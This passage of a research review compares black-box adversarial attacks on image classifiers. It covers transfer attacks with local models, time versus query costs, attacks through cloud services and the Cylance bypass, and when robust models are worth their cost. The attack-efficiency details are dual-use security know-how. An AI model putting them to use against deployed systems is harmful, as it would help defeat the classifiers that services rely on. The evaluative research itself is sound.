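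$$1 + 2{,}317\,r \approx 117, \quad\text{so}\quad r \approx 0.05$$

About 95 percent of the candidates would have fooled the target on the first try. If ODS-RGF needed its average number of queries for each of the remaining 5 percent, the combination would need about 63 queries per seed and would beat Hybrid-Square. The remaining seeds may well be harder than average, so the actual number could be higher. But a fair test of ODS would start both attacks from the same failed candidates.

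The calculation also shows a weakness in the table's averages. If 95 percent of the seeds take one query and the rest take more than 2,000, hardly any seed takes close to the average of 117. Evans, Suya and Tian had criticized averages as a measure in their 2018 poster.

More generally, Suya and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes an attack compare it with older attacks that were also allowed to use everything the new one uses. For attacks that rely on the attacker's own data, they also recommend varying the amount of data to find the point where methods designed for plentiful data stop working and those designed for scarce data become the better choice.

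An attacker can also use queries to gain knowledge. Model extraction trains a copy of the target on its answers, and model inversion reconstructs data that resembles the target's training set. Either could give the attacker better local models. The survey discusses using them this way but doesn't test it, and notes that the number of queries required may be unrealistic. DisGUIDE, an extraction method that starts with no data, needs at least four million queries for a CIFAR-10 model. An attacker would have to plan a very large number of later attacks to justify that many queries.

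### Which local models, and whether to query at all

Hybrid-Square's low average depends on candidates that transfer, and therefore on the choice of local models. Brau, Pintor and colleagues studied that choice directly in *TransferBench* (2025). Their benchmark, published at NeurIPS, covers 15 attacks and 11 target models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Battista Biggio, whose name Evans had attached to the standard definition of adversarial examples, is a co-author.

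The benchmark concentrates on attacks that combine several local models and claim to need only a few queries. These attacks typically search for a change $\delta$ that lowers a weighted sum of losses, where $L_i$ is the loss of local model $i$ for the attacker's goal:

$$\delta(w) = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, L_i(x+\delta)$$

The attacker sends the result to the target, uses the answer to adjust the weights $w$, and repeats. Brau and colleagues list the number of local models $m$ that each published attack used. The 2020 hybrid attack used three, while *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), which averaged as few as three queries per ImageNet image, used twenty.

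Brau and colleagues ran the attacks with local models from the target's family and from other families, and also against robust targets. They included simple baselines, such as giving every local model the same weight and using queries only to check whether a candidate had worked. Success rates were high within a family and dropped sharply across families, and attacking robust targets remained an open problem. Adjusting the weights never improved on equal weights, and the published methods did worse than the baselines in every scenario.

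This casts doubt on the usual explanation for very low query counts. The three-query average may be due more to twenty well-chosen local models than to what the attacker learned from the target's answers. The finding also fits the 2020 experiments, where most of the reduction in queries came from trying each candidate once. But it applies to attacks that aim to succeed within a few queries, not to long searches like those of AutoZOOM and NES.

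The survey's scheme also leaves out model family, which made a large difference to success in Brau and colleagues' results. The scheme counts local models and targets trained on the same dataset as having complete overlap, whatever their families. In the survey's own transfer experiments, Suya and colleagues used DenseNet-121, Inception-v4, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 as local models, and their normally trained targets were DenseNet201, Inception-v3, ResNet101 and VGG19. Every one of those targets had a close relative among the local models, which favours the attacker, but an attacker who doesn't know the target's family can't count on that.

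Later work supports the view that the local model matters, with some complications. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that plain PGD on a single robust local model reached an average success rate of 78.5 percent in untargeted attacks with a budget of 16/255. PGD has no special technique for improving transfer, so the paper concludes that this common test can overestimate how well an attack method transfers.

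Choosing the most robust local model available is not a reliable strategy, however. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and used models from across the ranking as local models for nine attacks on the others. Robustness made no significant difference to transfer. This doesn't contradict the 2020 result, because all 68 models had some defence, whereas the 2020 result compared robust local models with normal ones and found that the robust ones transferred much better to a robust target. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) likewise found that transfer depends on how closely the local model and the target match in robustness.

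The attack method can still matter a great deal. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) describes O-Attack, a transfer attack on commercial models that take both images and text. O-Attack succeeded 60.0 percent of the time with one local model and 81.4 percent with three. An earlier method, FOA-Attack, succeeded 46.2 percent of the time with three. These results show that a better method can make up for having fewer local models. The targets aren't image classifiers, though, so the results don't overturn Brau and colleagues' ranking.

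## What the attack costs: running time, harder tests and real services

Counting queries doesn't help compare transfer attacks, because each sends the target one input per attempt. Researchers usually compare them after the same number of optimization steps on the local models. Suya and colleagues object that no attacker has a reason to stop at a fixed number of steps. An attacker wants the highest possible success rate, within the time available if there is a deadline.

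### Steps or minutes

Researchers commonly allow ten steps for an untargeted attack. Few test targeted attacks, and Suya and colleagues took a limit of 40 steps from one of the papers that did. They call such limits arbitrary. To see how much the limit mattered, they ran targeted attacks for 100 steps, then again for 30 minutes on each batch of five images. They checked the images against the target after every step.

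They started with 20 attacks that extend I-FGSM, a close relative of PGD, and chose 11 that ranged from fast to slow. All the attacks used the same four local models, a budget of 16/255, and the same 100 ImageNet photographs, which every target classified correctly before the attack.

Two of the attacks changed places. After equal numbers of steps against the target DenseNet201, MIDI-FGSM was slightly behind SMI-FGSM, an attack that combines gradient information from different regions of the image. But MIDI-FGSM ran nearly twice as fast, so it took about twice as many steps in the same time and came out ahead. If $s(n)$ is an attack's success rate after $n$ steps and $c$ is the time per step, the usual comparison is between $s_A(n)$ and $s_B(n)$. An attacker with time $T$ would instead compare

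$$s_A\!\left(\frac{T}{c_A}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad s_B\!\left(\frac{T}{c_B}\right)$$

The longer runs also showed that 40 steps had been far too few. MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20 percent to nearly 80 percent, in less time than the Admix-FGSM attack needed for 40 steps. SMIMI-FGSM, which adds momentum to SMI-FGSM, rose from about 75 to about 85 percent.

Part of this gain may come from the step size, which the researchers set to the budget divided by 40. A pixel can reach the budget's limit in 40 steps only if every step moves it in the same direction. An attack that stops at 40 steps has probably not used its whole budget, and larger steps might have produced some of the same gain sooner.

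One objection to comparing attacks by running time is that it depends on the hardware and the code. Suya and colleagues used a single graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory and ran one job at a time so that other jobs wouldn't slow it down. They limited batches to five images so that every attack would fit in memory. A larger card could process more images at once, which might help some attacks more than others, and better code could close a twofold gap in speed. They acknowledge in a footnote that timing an attack and counting its operations both have merits and limitations. They chose total time because the running times of an attack's components are hard to standardize across machines.

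The objection applies to the reversal between MIDI-FGSM and SMI-FGSM, which might not happen on another machine, but not to the finding that most attacks improve after step 40, which also appears when progress is measured in steps. Papers could report the success rate at each step and the time per step, so readers could work out the result for their own hardware.

Thirty minutes for five images is six minutes per image. An attacker who needs only a few images can easily wait that long, and would choose the attack with the highest final success rate even if it is slow. Speed matters more to someone who needs thousands of images, or who needs one quickly.

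### Knowing when to stop

An attacker who can't query the target has to use the local models to decide when to stop, but success on them is a poor predictor of success on the target. Suya and colleagues found that success on the local models reached 100 percent almost immediately, while success on the target was still low. Stopping then would forfeit most of the success rate the attack would eventually reach on the target.

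The local loss is a little more informative, but it can also be misleading. In SMIMI-FGSM's targeted attack on DenseNet201, the loss was still falling after success on the target had levelled off, between about 500 and 750 seconds. Waiting for the loss to settle would have wasted time but done little harm. But against a robust version of Inception-v3, the untargeted attack's success rate peaked at around ten steps, while the local loss kept improving until the end of the run. The extra steps fitted the images more closely to the local models without making them more effective against the target.

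The researchers advise against using local success or local loss to decide when to stop, and leave finding a better signal to future work. This complicates their other recommendation, to run attacks until the success rate levels off. A researcher can see when that happens by testing the target after every step, but the attacker in a pure transfer attack cannot test the target. The best rate in a long run is therefore what an attacker could achieve with perfect timing, and a real attacker would probably do worse. An attacker who can send a few queries could avoid the problem by trying the image on the target at several points during the run.

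Adding computation also helps less after a while. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses the gradient to find promising changes, then tries many of them at each step. Trying more per step raised the success rate only up to a point.

### Harder tests

Almost every attack succeeds nearly 100 percent of the time in an untargeted test on a normal model with a large perturbation budget, so such a test can't show which attack is better. Suya and colleagues made the test harder by requiring a specific wrong label, halving the budget to 8/255, or using a robust target model.

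The differences between attacks then became visible. With half the budget, some attacks succeeded less than 60 percent of the time. Against a robust target, the best and worst attacks were about 30 percentage points apart, and the gap was similar in targeted attacks. SMIMI-FGSM did well in most of these tests, but VMI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM beat it against a second robust target. A ranking from one hard test doesn't reliably hold in another, so the researchers recommend using several.

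Brau and colleagues made a similar complaint about attacks that combine several local models. They called earlier evaluations of these attacks "systematically biased" because the conditions were too favorable.

### Queries or computing time

The most efficient query attack also depends on which resource is scarce. Suya and colleagues compared two attacks that use only the label the target returns. BayesOpt fits a statistical model to all the answers so far and uses it to choose the next query. Every answer makes that model larger, so the attack becomes slow and uses a lot of memory. RayS searches with much simpler calculations. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, BayesOpt succeeded more often when queries were few, but RayS succeeded much more often for the same local computing time.

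When the target returned all its scores, there was no such trade-off. The Square Attack beat a version of BayesOpt on both measures, although BayesOpt was designed for attackers who can make only a few queries. The test was also fairly easy, since about 35 percent of the images fooled the target on the Square Attack's first query, which only adds random noise.

Local computing time leaves out the time an attacker spends waiting for the target to answer. If an attack sends $q$ queries one after another, waits $d$ seconds for each answer and computes for $c$ seconds between queries, it takes

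$$T = q\,(d + c)$$

If the target runs on the attacker's own machine inside a secure enclave, $d$ is small and an attack with quick calculations has the advantage. Over a slow connection, $d$ can outweigh $c$, and the attack with the fewest queries may finish first. BayesOpt could therefore be faster than RayS against a remote service, even though it needs more local computing time.

### Attacks through a cloud service

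In *Distributed Black-box Attack* (2022, revised 2025), Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström put the response time of a cloud service at 0.5 to 2 seconds per query. A local model on a graphics card can answer more than 100 queries per second. The table applies their range to query counts from earlier experiments to show how long the waiting alone would take. Those experiments used different tests, so the rows don't rank the attacks fairly.

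| Attack | Average queries | Waiting time, one query at a time |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO, ImageNet | more than 2,000,000 | at least 12 to 46 days |
| AutoZOOM from local candidates, ImageNet | 30,089 | 4 to 17 hours |
| NES from local candidates, ImageNet | 14,430 | 2 to 8 hours |
| Square Attack | 2,317 | 19 to 77 minutes |
| Hybrid-Square | 117 | 1 to 4 minutes |

An attacker can save time by sending several queries at once. Wu and colleagues tested this on two commercial services. With 20 simultaneous queries, the average time per query on Google Cloud Vision fell from 447 to 56 milliseconds. On Imagga it fell only from 1,688 to 1,099 milliseconds, so the benefit depends heavily on the service. They also built their own service, DeepAPI, where attacking many images in parallel cut the total time by a factor of about five. This suits a batch attacker, who has many seeds to attack. Sending queries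 in parallel doesn't reduce how many are needed, so the fees and the number of suspicious requests stay the same.

Wu and colleagues also argue that many published success rates are too high because researchers tested on local models and skipped steps that a real service requires. An attacker usually has to send an ordinary image file, often a JPEG, whose compression can erase part of a small change. The service then shrinks the image to the size its model accepts. Some researchers add their changes after this step, which assumes the attacker knows that size and leaves far fewer pixels to search. The Bandits attack sends pixel values below 0 or above 255, which a real service would reject.

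To measure the effect, they attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs on local models and through DeepAPI, with at most 1,000 queries per image. The Square Attack succeeded less often through the service and needed more queries. Bandits did much worse, because shrinking an image ignores many of its pixels, and changing those pixels gives no information about the gradient. SimBA, a simpler attack, did about equally well in both tests but succeeded only about 5 percent of the time.

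The success rates come from DeepAPI, which runs well-known public models, not from Google or Imagga. The experiment is good evidence that file formats and resizing make query attacks harder, but it doesn't show much about how well any company's own model would resist them.

Two older papers did report attacks on commercial services, with high success rates. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020) describes a transfer attack that fooled services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai more than 90 percent of the time, with two queries per image. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019) reports that changes such as adding noise, rotating the image or removing color fooled Amazon's service about half the time and the other three companies' services about 100 percent of the time.

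These results are consistent with those of Wu and colleagues, who tested long searches for small changes. A rotated or visibly noisy image survives compression and resizing, and making one requires no search. The services have probably changed since 2020, so the exact rates may no longer hold. But an attacker who didn't mind a visible change had an option that took far less effort than any query attack in the table.

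### What real attackers do

All of these experiments attacked image classifiers, not security products. Other researchers have claimed that attacks on images can be adapted to malware detectors, but Suya and colleagues note there is little evidence that anyone would use extensive image tests to choose which attack to adapt.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence about security products. The researchers, who came from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector, which had been uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data.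 The researchers examined a small number of the rest and found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. A successful adversarial example might never reach an incident database, because the victim may not notice it or know how the attacker made it. The phishing sample also contains only pages that the detector could not classify confidently, so it leaves out any that the detector confidently classified as harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the limit, answering "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

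Their account of Facebook's spam filter gives another reason to doubt that query attacks would work in practice. The filter has four layers, and the first ones are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that send many queries. Only a few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The result takes time to appear, and attackers may not know which layer stopped them or that a model was involved. An attack that succeeds against a single model in an experiment has been tested against only one part of such a system.

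Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that the number of queries is too simple a measure of the resources an attack requires. In a 2021 contest to get past phishing detectors, which ranked teams by queries, the winning team used 320 but submitted last. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal might well prefer to finish sooner, even if that took more queries. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

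Suya and colleagues cite this work to justify measuring how long attacks take, and agree that the total effort of completing an attack is what matters. But their experiments measure only computing time. When they tried to run another Bayesian attack with better published results, its code was extremely slow, the attack failed, and its authors didn't answer their questions. A criminal would have lost the same working hours, which running time doesn't include.

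*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same argument to another kind of security product, systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. Outsiders can't normally query these systems, and the features of network traffic depend on each other, so an attacker can't change one freely. According to the paper, simple changes made without gradients or queries are the more practical threat.

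### When a robust model is worth its cost

If attacks cost more than experiments suggest, defenders may have less reason to accept the drawbacks of a robust model, which is expensive to train and usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, work out when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose that a normal model has accuracy $A$, that a share $p$ of its inputs are attacks, and that a robust model's accuracy is lower by $z$. An ordinary mistake costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model makes no more mistakes on attacks than on other inputs. Leaving out the cost of training, the robust model is worthwhile if $z$ is below

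$$z^* = \frac{p\,c_a\,A}{(1-p)\,c_n + p\,c_a}$$

If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, this reduces to $z^* = pA$. If the original model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of inputs are attacks, a robust model may lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the limit rises to about 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the two harms can differ by orders of magnitude, as when a fraudster moves a loan out of reach of the courts.

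The formula makes robust models look better than they are in one respect, because attacks often still fool them. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network, for example, misclassified more than half of the images under attack. The formula also leaves out training, which Raff and colleagues say can require 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing.

The result depends heavily on $p$, which few companies know. Raff and colleagues rate black-box attacks on a deployed model as realistic but infrequent, though they say this is their own judgment. They suggest that companies check a random sample of predictions by hand to put a likely upper limit on $p$. They also recommend cheaper ways to discourage attackers, such as requiring a credit card to sign up, adding hand-written rules, and retraining the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. Quarterly retraining might disrupt an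 attack that takes weeks to prepare but would do little against one that takes minutes.

Raff and colleagues apply the same reasoning to model extraction. Other researchers had copied a machine-translation model, but only for one pair of languages. A commercial service covers more than 100 languages, so an attacker would have to repeat the attack over 5,000 times and collect original sentences for each language. They conclude that a competitor would do better to build its own system.

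Raff and colleagues still recommend robust models for some organizations, including governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build into their products. They also recommend them for software that runs on the customer's own computer, where an attacker can study it with unlimited queries. One example is the antivirus program Cylance, which used a list of trusted features to avoid blocking harmless files. Anyone could extract the list from the program and insert the trusted strings into malware, which Cylance then accepted as harmless. They consider a robust model one of the few workable defences for such software, although the attack on Cylance required no gradients.
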